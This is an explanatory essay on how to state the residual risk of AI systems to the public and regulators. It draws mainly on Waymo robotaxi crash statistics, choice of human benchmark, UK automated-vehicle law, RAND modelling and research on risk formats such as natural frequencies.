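# Communicating the residual risk of AI systems to the public and to regulators

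## Residual risk and the ways to state a small failure rate

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's makers and operators have applied its safeguards. Every AI system in use carries some. Driverless taxis still crash occasionally, and chatbots that refuse nearly all dangerous requests still answer a few. Whoever reports this risk to passengers, voters and officials can state it per mile, per trip or per lifetime, as a percentage below the human rate, or with a word such as "low". These descriptions can all be accurate and still lead people to different judgements.

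The term "residual risk" comes from risk management. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci et al., 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, traces it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which asks organisations to document and communicate the risk left after treatment and to compare it with a stated tolerance. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither text specifies what counts as acceptable. The paper argues that a low probability is not enough to make a risk acceptable. An irreversible catastrophe may be intolerable even if it is very unlikely, while a frequent failure may be acceptable if its effects are contained and easy to repair. A small risk can also fall entirely on workers or bystanders who never agreed to it. A failure rate therefore describes only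 part of residual risk, because it leaves out how severe the harm is and who bears it.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use in which they could have occurred. This denominator can be measured in miles, trips, requests or attack attempts. Three serious crashes would be a terrible record for a fleet that had driven one million miles, but a very good one for a fleet that had driven a few hundred million.

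Absolute risk is the rate or probability of harm, such as 2 in 10 million. Relative risk reduction is the percentage by which one risk is lower than another, and it doesn't show how large either risk is. A fall from 20 in 100 to 1 in 100 is a 95% reduction, and so is a fall from 20 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. For AI systems, the higher risk is often a human benchmark, the rate at which people cause or are involved in the same kind of failure.

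### One robotaxi record, restated

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes enough numbers on its safety page to convert between all these forms. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes (55 fewer) with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

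Before rounding, the reduction is 94.82%. If 55 crashes are 94.82% of the human total, that total is about 58, and Waymo's own count is about 3. The figures for single cities also imply 3 crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in the other three areas. Those 3 are real crashes, while the 58 is a prediction, which Waymo (2025) defines in the data dictionary for its downloads as the average number of crashes at the benchmark rate over the miles Waymo drove.

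| Form | Waymo | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | about 3 | about 58 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Miles per crash | 90 million | 4.7 million |
| Chance over 500,000 miles | 1 in 180 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance over a five-mile ride | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 940,000 |
| Five-mile rides without such a crash | 99.999994% | 99.99989% |

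The chances in the table assume a constant crash rate. At *r* crashes per mile, the chance of at least one crash in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−*rm*), which is almost exactly *rm* when *rm* is tiny. For a five-mile Waymo ride, the chance is 5 × 0.011 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 1 in 18 million. For a human driver over 500,000 miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.107 and the chance of at least one is 0.101, or roughly 1 in 10.

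The relative form spreads most easily because it fits in a headline and shows whether the cars do better than people. It can also change without any new crashes. Waymo's page showed 92% fewer serious crashes for the period to December 2025, 94% fewer to March 2026 and 95% fewer to June, all based on about 3 Waymo crashes. The percentage rose because the cars kept driving and no further serious crash entered the count. The same change looks much larger as a multiple, going from about 13 times fewer to about 19 times fewer. Waymo's announcement of September 2026 rounds the latter to "20x fewer". One more crash would have reduced the multiple to about 15, and a count as low as 3 leaves a wide margin of uncertainty around every figure in the table.

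Counts of crashes avoided give a sense of scale that percentages lack, and they can reverse the ranking of results. The 82% reduction in crashes with any reported injury is smaller than the 95% reduction in serious crashes, but it amounts to 841 fewer crashes, compared with 55. The September announcement presented those 841 crashes as at least 841 people who avoided injury, and a footnote explained that this assumes at least one injured person per crash. Working from the same release, Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) led with the percentage, while Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, led with the injuries avoided. Such counts also grow with the fleet, even if the driving doesn't improve.

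A failure rate can also be stated per unit of time. In March, Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every 8 days. The same record implies that the fleet would be in such a crash about once every 14 weeks. Waymo did not publish that second figure, and seeing both gives a reader a rather different picture than seeing only the first.

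Researchers like crashes per million miles because this measure shows the two absolute rates side by side. But few people can picture 0.01 of a crash, and rounding such small rates distorts the comparison. Dividing 0.21 by 0.01 gives 21, when the true ratio is about 19. Pooling the cities also hides a large difference in the human benchmark, which is 0.10 in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco.

Inverting the rate gives a more vivid number, 90 million miles per crash, but differences between such numbers mislead. Waymo illustrates this with an example from a checklist of good practice for such studies. One automated system goes 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against 250,000. Both beat their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first reduces crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

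A risk can also be stated per ride or per lifetime. Over five miles, both risks are so small that a passenger might reasonably ignore them, and they differ by about one in a million. Over 500,000 miles, which is 10,000 miles a year for fifty years, the human figure is 1 in 10 and the gap is hard to ignore, although neither rate per mile has changed. The length of a lifetime of driving is also a choice. Waymo described 170 million miles as 200 human lifetimes, or 850,000 miles each, which makes the chances roughly 1 in 106 for Waymo and 1 in 6 for human drivers. A lifetime figure also assumes that today's rate will hold for decades, which is an odd assumption about software that its maker keeps replacing.

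Describing a small failure rate in words loses the most information. "Very low" describes 1 in 18 million and 1 in 940,000 equally well.

Natural frequencies are easily confused with simple frequencies such as "1 in 18 million". A natural frequency is a count of joint events, such as having a disease and testing positive for it, that keeps the base rate visible. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, gives the example of a screening test. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have colorectal cancer, and 15 of them test positive. Of the other 9,970, 300 also test positive, so 15 of the 315 people with a positive result have the disease. Waymo's data can be presented in a similar form: of roughly 183 crashes with any reported injury, about 3 were serious.

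### What counts as a crash here

These are rates of vehicles involved in crashes, which differ from rates of crashes because most human crashes involve more than one car. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company knows only its own cars' miles, so the fair comparison is with the rate of human-driven vehicles in crashes. Comparing it with the rate of crashes would make the robotaxi look about twice as dangerous as it is.

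The rates also include crashes regardless of who was injured or who caused them. In January 2025 an empty Waymo was stopped in traffic in San Francisco when an SUV hit the car behind it at extreme speed, pushing that car into the Waymo. A person in one of the other vehicles died, and the crash counts against Waymo in the same way as one in which its car runs somebody over. Waymo had to report it under the Standing General Order, the US order that since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account.

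Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Anyone who reads the crash rate as a measure of the software's mistakes will therefore overestimate them. The human benchmark also includes drivers whom someone else hit.

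Crash rates leave out some mistakes. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. According to a rider in Miami, another Waymo blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes while cars swerved past. This was hazardous, but no crash rate would include it because no one crashed.

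The five-mile figure of 1 in 18 million is the chance that the car will be in a crash that seriously hurts or kills somebody. It is not a passenger's own chance of injury, because the numerator includes pedestrians and people in other cars, and the denominator includes miles that the taxi drove empty.

### Who is reading

A passenger choosing a ride wants to know how risky this trip is, in this city, compared with the other ways of getting there. The per-ride figure comes closest to answering that. However, the benchmark covers everyone driving on the local roads, including drunk and tired drivers, whereas the passenger's real alternative may be a professional driver in a newish car. Waymo points out that there are no public data for calculating a crash rate for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

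Someone judging a policy, such as whether the city should welcome more robotaxis, needs to know the total harm and who suffers it. The 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark, may matter more to this person than any figure for passengers, because pedestrians did not choose to take part. The total also depends on the size of the fleet, so the number of crashes can rise while the rate falls if the cars drive more.

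A regulator deciding on a permit has to judge the software that will drive next year, and one considering a recall has to judge a particular defect. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, records that Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in a June 2026 recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones. The 95% figure had no bearing on that decision because it covers only surface streets. Even a figure that included freeways could stay excellent over hundreds of millions of miles while one version of the software handled one situation badly.

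Waymo gives the public a comparison with human drivers but does not offer it as proof that its cars are safe enough. It uses a safety case to make that claim and to decide whether to put a car on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

There are three main views on how best to state residual risk. One is that AI systems should be compared with the people they replace, because a risk that looks frightening in isolation may be far smaller than the one society already lives with. Critics of relative figures want absolute rates with a stated denominator, so that readers can see how much harm there is and work out what it means for their own use. Others doubt that any single rate can support a decision, and want safety arguments that a reviewer can challenge, along with limits agreed before the results come in.

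People disagree partly about ethics, specifically whether doing better than the average person is enough to make a risk acceptable, and who gets to decide that. They also disagree about whether a lay reader can use a figure like 1 in 18 million, how well a past average predicts the next release's performance, and which humans belong in the benchmark. For example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) looked at crashes a person would typically report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than human drivers.

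## The case for comparing AI systems with people

A robotaxi ride usually replaces a drive that a person would otherwise have made, and that person might have crashed too. Keeping the robotaxi off the road therefore leaves the risk of human driving in place. This is the starting point for people who want residual risk stated against a human benchmark. A city choosing between robotaxis and human drivers needs to know the risks of both, and a count of robotaxi failures covers only the first.

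Waymo compares its crash record with the status quo to estimate what effect its driving has. Researchers asked the same question about electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking when those were new. Waymo counts fewer crashes as a benefit, but it argues that its cars are "safe enough" in its safety case, and uses the crash record afterwards to check that the process worked.

Counting only the machine's failures is especially misleading on the roads because human crashes are so common. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who puts US road deaths at more than 39,000 in a year, or over 100 a day. Few of them make the news outside the place where they happened. By contrast, O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...*, reports that when a Waymo hit a motorbike in south London in June 2026, many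 people who saw a photograph of the crash online took it as proof that driverless cars are dangerous. Waymo then told O'Malley that one of its staff had been driving the car manually.

Some critics object that machines make mistakes no person would, such as driving into floodwater or through an active crime scene, though people do drive into floodwater. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose writer discloses being married to a Google employee, replies that what matters is how often this happens compared with the human mistakes the machine avoids. A crash rate measures both kinds of mistake on one scale, provided they end in a crash. It also guards against the lazy argument that software must drive better because it never gets drunk. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* points out that monkeys don't get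 drunk either, so not getting drunk doesn't show that software drives well.

Slotkin takes the comparison furthest. Doctors sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo, and Slotkin thinks robotaxis have reached that point. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the data looked almost too good to be true. Schneier contrasts this with the view of a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who argues that a drug trial with as many deaths as automated driving has caused would surely have stopped, and that a drug company could not excuse those deaths by saying that cancer would have killed the patients anyway.

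This objection misdescribes trials. People die in trials of cancer drugs, and researchers check whether more patients die on the drug than in the control group, which is the same kind of comparison as judging AI systems against people. But the analogy also poses problems for Slotkin. Unlike patients who join a trial, pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis. Trials also assign the drug at random, whereas the human benchmark for robotaxis is an estimate based on other people's crashes.

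### What the ride replaces

The status quo argument works only if the machine replaces a human driver. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, and calls that unrealistic. That threshold depends on what the rides replace. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they removed before injury crashes went up. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk, a train journey or an evening at home adds risk to the roads because it removes no human driving.

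Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* prefers public transport as the standard, and cites an estimate that drivers die at 10 times the rate of transit riders. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) gives US figures for 2008 to 2017 that show an even larger gap for buses. Car occupants died at a rate of 0.28 per 100 million person-miles, compared with 0.015 for bus occupants. However, buses injured more people outside the vehicle, about 70 per 100 million vehicle-miles compared with about 36 for cars, although each bus mile also moves more passengers.

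The Argument accepts that robotaxis may draw people off trains but treats this as a separate matter from whether Waymo's cars are safe. That is fair when judging how well the software drives, but a city that wants fewer injuries has to consider both the safety of the cars and the loss of train passengers.

### The cost of waiting

If AI systems are judged against the status quo, the harm from delaying them counts too. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, tried to estimate this harm for automated vehicles in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). Their model takes assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly automated vehicles will spread and improve, whether older ones can be upgraded, and how safe ordinary cars will become. It then calculates yearly road deaths with and without automated vehicles. Kalra and Groves stress that the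 model does not predict any of these inputs.

They ran it on 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human | nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | by 2035 | from 2040 |
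| Share of US miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early launch saved more lives than waiting in all 500 futures over the long run, and in most of them over the near term.

Very little of the benefit comes from the first cars. The US had roughly 37,000 road deaths in 2016. At that rate, cars that were 10% safer and did 5% of the driving would prevent about 185 deaths a year, while cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of it would prevent about 26,600. The case for launching early therefore depends on the claim that it brings the larger reductions sooner. In the model, it does so because the cars improve faster when they drive more, and because buyers, who switch slowly, start switching earlier.

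Launching a mediocre car could also set the technology back. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and lead to the greatest loss of life, and she thought the right moment to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suffered a smaller setback of this kind. Its programme effectively ended after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian whom another car had already hit and the company misled regulators about it. Waymo carried on, so the damage did not spread to the whole industry. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and says this did not influence the research.

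Waymo still cites RAND's work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection. By its own figures, though, Waymo largely no longer faces the choice RAND modelled, between deploying imperfect cars and waiting for nearly perfect ones. It reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes, more than the 90% reduction that RAND called nearly perfect, although RAND was counting deaths and Waymo has not driven enough miles to report on deaths separately. The modelling now matters more for newer companies whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers, and for places where the evidence is weaker. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), for instance, the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from US cities would carry over to London's complex roads.

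### Which human?

The usual benchmark is the average driver. Because that average includes drunk and distracted driving, Goodall describes a machine that matches it as somewhere between drunk and sober. To measure how often better drivers crash, Goodall used a study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers over 30 million miles, including uneventful driving as well as crashes. "Model" driving, meaning sober, rested, attentive and cautious, accounted for about 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Model drivers therefore crash about a third less than average (12.3 / 18.7 = 0.66), or 13.5 times per million miles instead of 20.2.

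Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Leaving out drunk driving lowers the rate only from 20.2 to 20.1 crashes per million miles, while leaving out distracted driving lowers it to 13.5. However, the study counted bumps that did no damage, and alcohol may matter much more in serious crashes. Drivers with a child in the back seat crashed only 6.7 times per million miles, so people can do better than even model driving.

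These numbers partly support the objection that the average driver is too low a bar. RAND's early car, 10% safer than average, would crash about 35% more often than Goodall's model driver. A regulator could truthfully tell the public that the car was safer than a human, even though it would crash more often than a sober, attentive driver. The choice of benchmark matters less for Waymo. If the model driver also had one-third fewer injury crashes than average, which is a rough assumption, Waymo's 82% reduction would become about 73%.

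Defenders of the average can reply that drunk and distracted people really are on the roads, and that some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have been among them. Leaving these drivers out of the benchmark would give the wrong estimate of how far total harm will fall. Society also tolerates some of this risk already, since it could require speed limiters and alcohol locks in all new cars but doesn't. Goodall raises this point but still thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a machine that crashes as often as a person who occasionally breaks the law. The average seems to be the right benchmark for estimating the effect on a city's casualties, but a poor one for deciding what a company may put on the road.

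Waymo tests its software against a stricter human benchmark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, in scenarios where another road user starts the conflict. The model's response times come from data on people who were watching the road. Waymo can make the test harder by adjusting these times, which is rather like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. Nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired with their eyes on the road, so there is no crash rate for such drivers to compare with a robotaxi's.

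A third option is to compare robotaxis with people driving new cars. Newer cars have better safety features, so a comparison with all cars on the road may attribute to the software a benefit that comes from better brakes and airbags. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. It had 88% and 86% fewer property damage claims, respectively. The age of the car therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage, at least in insurance claims.

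### The "careful and competent" driver

The UK has put a human comparator into statute. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which had not come into force by August 2026, requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without these vehicles. The first aim sets a standard for the vehicle, while the second writes the status quo argument into law. A fleet of very safe robotaxis could meet the first aim but fail the second if it added enough traffic.

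The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, proposes the lowest safety level the Act allows, which is "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The department argues that this is above average, because average drivers include skilled people who don't always take care and people who are drunk or distracted. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier offered three options: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who answered agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

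Some respondents to a later call for evidence thought that "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines with such capabilities. The department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the draft international rules would delay the vehicles and their benefits. The second point repeats RAND's argument, which depends on the vehicles being safe enough that delaying them would lead to more deaths.

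The lower standard is hard to measure too. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials are too small to test one and collision statistics arrive only after a vehicle is on the road. It proposes instead to judge how a vehicle behaves, including how it anticipates hazards and treats other road users. This assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do, and that assumption will have to be tested against the annual reports the Act requires. Under the draft principles, companies that offer statistical comparisons should compare their vehicles with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places, so comparing crash rates with those of all drivers in Phoenix would not be enough.

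None of these benchmarks settles who should bear the remaining risk. Goodall gives the example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Many people would reject it even though it saves 900 lives overall. The draft British principles, which are meant to prevent such shifts in risk, state that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users.

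### When AI assists a person

In medicine, AI often works alongside the people it is compared with. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of reading breast scans from almost 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored the scans first, sent most of them to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the control group. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

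Those results describe the radiologist and the software working together. The software might miss cancers that the radiologist catches, or lead the radiologist to dismiss something they would otherwise have noticed. Testing the software alone would reveal neither effect. When AI assists people, the useful comparison is between people working with it and people working without it. The result can change if people come to trust the software more or less, even if the software stays the same.

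Supervised driving has the same problem. According to Goodall, safety drivers in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles of testing between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. A low crash rate in those tests was therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform alone. It can also be hard to decide whose failure to count. In the London collision that O'Malley describes, the car had been driving itself until it stopped in traffic, and then the human took over, pulled out and hit a motorbike. That crash would count against the car and its supervisor together, but not against the software alone.

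## The case for absolute rates with a stated denominator

Many researchers who study how people read risk object to relative figures such as "95% fewer crashes than human drivers", which hide the size of both risks. Most of them work in medicine, where patients have to weigh a treatment's benefits against its side effects. They want readers to see the absolute risk with its denominator, and all the risks they have to compare in the same format.

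Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), a review from an organisation that assesses medical evidence, uses an osteoporosis drug as an example. Of the people who don't take it, 10% break a hip within three years, compared with 5% of those who do. The relative risk reduction is 50%, and the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points. Doctors would say the number needed to treat is 20, because 20 people have to take the drug for one to avoid a fracture.

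Suppose the drug also doubled the risk of a rare side effect, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Out of 10,000 people, 500 would avoid a broken hip and one more would suffer the side effect. Reporting only that one risk halved and the other doubled would make the drug sound as if it did more harm than good. Cochrane argues against reporting relative figures alone because they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. Likewise, if an AI safeguard halves the number of dangerous answers and doubles the number of harmless requests the model refuses, nobody can judge the trade-off without knowing how many of each there were.

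### A percentage of what?

Skubisz, Reimer and Hoffrage write in *Communicating Quantitative Risk Information* that the main source of confusion about risk figures is the reference class, the set of people or events a figure applies to. They describe a survey that asked pedestrians in five countries what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days that follow weather like today's. About two-thirds of the Americans understood it that way, but only a fifth to a third of those in the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and Greece did. Many of the others thought it would rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the area.

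AI failure rates can cause the same confusion. "The model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time" might refer to all requests or only to requests for something harmful. If 1 request in 1,000 asks for something harmful, the model gives 1 harmful answer per 100 requests on the first reading and 1 per 100,000 on the second.

Even a stated denominator involves a choice. Skubisz and colleagues give the example of comparing planes with trains, where dividing accidents by miles travelled can lead to a different conclusion from dividing them by trips. Flights are long, so counting by the mile favours planes. Stating the denominator lets a reader notice the choice and object to it, though it doesn't make the choice right.

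### Natural frequencies and an AI detector

The format of a risk matters most when the reader has to combine several rates. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes asking 160 gynaecologists how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. He told them that 1% of women have breast cancer, that the test detects 90% of cancers, and that it comes back positive for 9% of women without cancer. The correct answer is about 9%, but 60% of the gynaecologists said 80% to 90%, and 19% said 1%.

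Anyone who runs a detector for AI misuse faces the same problem. Take a hypothetical monitor that flags chatbot conversations in which the user wants help with a cyberattack. One conversation in 1,000 is a real attempt. The monitor flags 90% of real attempts and 1% of innocent conversations. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged conversation is a real attempt:

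(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

Few people can do this in their heads. Natural frequencies, which are counts of joint events, make it much easier. Out of 10,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real attempts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent conversations | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 109 conversations, of which 9, or about 1 in 12, are real attempts. These counts make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate. A reader who has only the percentages must first multiply each by the size of its group, because the 90% is a share of the very small group of real attempts and the 1% is a share of the very large group of other conversations.

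The table also shows the residual risk, one missed attempt per 10,000 conversations, which can't be worked out from the 90% detection rate alone. If attempts became ten times as common, the same monitor, with the same detection and false alarm rates, would miss 10 attempts per 10,000 conversations, and nearly half of its flags would be real (90 out of 189).

Gigerenzer, who introduced the term "natural frequencies" with Ulrich Hoffrage, distinguishes them from simple frequencies such as "20 in every 1,000". In 2011 a medical trial concluded that natural frequencies were not the best way to present the benefits and harms of treatment, which seemed to contradict Cochrane. Gigerenzer replied that the trial had never tested natural frequencies, because it had compared percentages such as "2% of people had diarrhoea" with simple frequencies. Neither format requires the reader to combine numbers,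 so switching between them saves no arithmetic. Researchers still use the term loosely. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, for instance, it covers any pair of whole numbers in the form "a out of b". A developer that rewrites an attack success rate of 0.2% as "2 in 1,000" may have made it easier to picture, but should not expect the benefits that Gigerenzer found from natural frequencies.

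Those benefits are large, but many people still get the answer wrong. Skubisz and colleagues describe a study of 48 physicians, who worked out the chance of disease correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis with much lower scores, 4% for probabilities and 24% for natural frequencies. In their own experiment, many participants lost the advantage by turning the counts back into probabilities before calculating. After one training session with Gigerenzer, 87% of the gynaecologists could convert the percentages into counts and find the answer. A company publishing results for its detector can't train its readers, so it would do better to give them the answer as well, by stating that 9 of these 109 flags were real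 and that the monitor missed one attempt.

### What the reviews found

Cochrane's reviewers searched for studies up to October 2007 and found 35, both randomised and non-randomised, with 83 comparisons between formats. People understood natural frequencies better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). If scores follow a bell curve, the typical reader of natural frequencies did better than about 75% of those who read percentages. All of these comparisons were about diagnostic or screening tests, so they support using natural frequencies for a detector like the one above, but they don't show that people understand "20 in 1,000" better than "2%".

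Cochrane compared relative reductions, absolute reductions and numbers needed to treat as ways of presenting the effects of treatments. The table gives the differences between formats, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the format named first scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the effect | Persuasiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative v. absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
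| Relative reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In the first row, people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well on average, which weakens one argument against relative figures. However, the interval for that result, from −0.39 to 0.43, leaves room for a real difference in either direction. Relative reductions persuaded people more, and that result is clearer, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.81. Someone can apparently understand a relative figure well and still be more impressed by it than by the same facts in absolute terms. Cochrane considers it uncertain whether relative figures help people make decisions that fit their own values.

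People understood the number needed to treat least well, which matters for robotaxis because it is tempting to use similar figures to describe their safety. Waymo's estimate that it prevents a serious-injury crash every 8 days is an example, with days of driving in place of patients. By Waymo's own record, it takes about a million five-mile robotaxi rides to avoid one such crash.

*Evidence-based risk communication* (2014), a systematic review of 91 studies, makes a stronger case for absolute figures. It concluded that people understood absolute risk reductions more accurately than relative ones, and seemed less likely to be swayed by them when deciding whether to accept a treatment. The evidence comparing frequencies such as "1 in 5" with percentages such as "20%" was inconclusive. This is compatible with Cochrane's 0.69, since "1 in 5" is a simple frequency. Most of the studies were small,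 and their settings and methods varied widely.

The 2014 review also found that bar graphs and icon arrays helped people understand risks. An icon array is a grid of figures with the people affected shown in colour. It works well for 5 in 100, but a chart of Waymo's 1 in 18 million would fill 18,000 pages at 1,000 figures per page. Most research on risk formats deals with side effects and diseases that are far more common than a serious robotaxi crash, so it is unclear how well the results apply to such small risks.

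More recently, the Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed experiments published up to 2020 on how patients and the public read health figures. It found 316 articles on probabilities alone. The reviewers rated each finding for credibility and called the evidence "strong" only when several credible findings largely agreed. The evidence on relative figures met that standard. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 14 of 17 findings, relative reductions affected people's intentions more than absolute figures did. The other three showed no significant difference.

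That result held whether the relative reduction appeared alone or with other statistics. Publishing the absolute rate next to a headline of "95% fewer" therefore gives readers the missing information but may not undo the headline's effect. There was too little evidence to draw any conclusion about trust, including whether absolute figures make the public trust a company more.

Writers also face a trade-off between persuading people and helping them calculate. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that people calculate differences between risks more easily from rates per 100 or per 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X". However, in one large study people answered questions about differences better with percentages. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (2025), by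 the project's leaders, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, concludes that no format is best for everything. The choice depends on whether the writer wants people to remember a risk, calculate with it or act on it. A company selling rides and an agency checking its claims may reasonably want different formats.

### "1 in X" and denominator neglect

People tend to judge the same absolute risk as larger, or worry about it more, when they read "1 in 20" instead of "5%" or "5 in 100". Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reported this "1 in X" effect in 16 of 22 findings and rated the evidence as strong. However, people judged a risk to be about the same size whether they read "5%" or "5 in 100".

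The "1 in X" format also makes comparison harder, because a bigger X means a smaller risk. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments on this in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*. In two of the more credible ones, people were better at picking the larger of two risks when the risks had the same denominator than when both were in "1 in X" form. Two other experiments found no difference. There is stronger evidence that matching denominators help with calculation.

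Waymo's risk of 1 in 18 million and the human benchmark of 1 in 940,000 are hard to compare because their denominators differ. Per billion five-mile rides, they become about 55 and 1,070 serious-injury crashes, so a reader can see at once which is larger and by roughly how much. The corresponding success rates, 99.999994% and 99.99989%, are much harder to compare. In experiments with far less extreme percentages, people remembered the figures less well with each added decimal place, and trusted them most when they had one decimal place or none.

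Denominator neglect is the tendency to focus on the number of bad outcomes and pay too little attention to how many chances there were for one. Someone might find 40 successful attacks in 100,000 attempts more alarming than 2 in 1,000, even though the second rate is five times as high. The evidence for this well-known idea is mixed. Ancker and colleagues describe a classic pair of experiments in which larger numerators affected people's feelings about a risk more than changes in the denominator did. But four of five later comparisons of rates with different denominators found no difference in how large the risk seemed, and the reviewers rated the evidence as insufficient.

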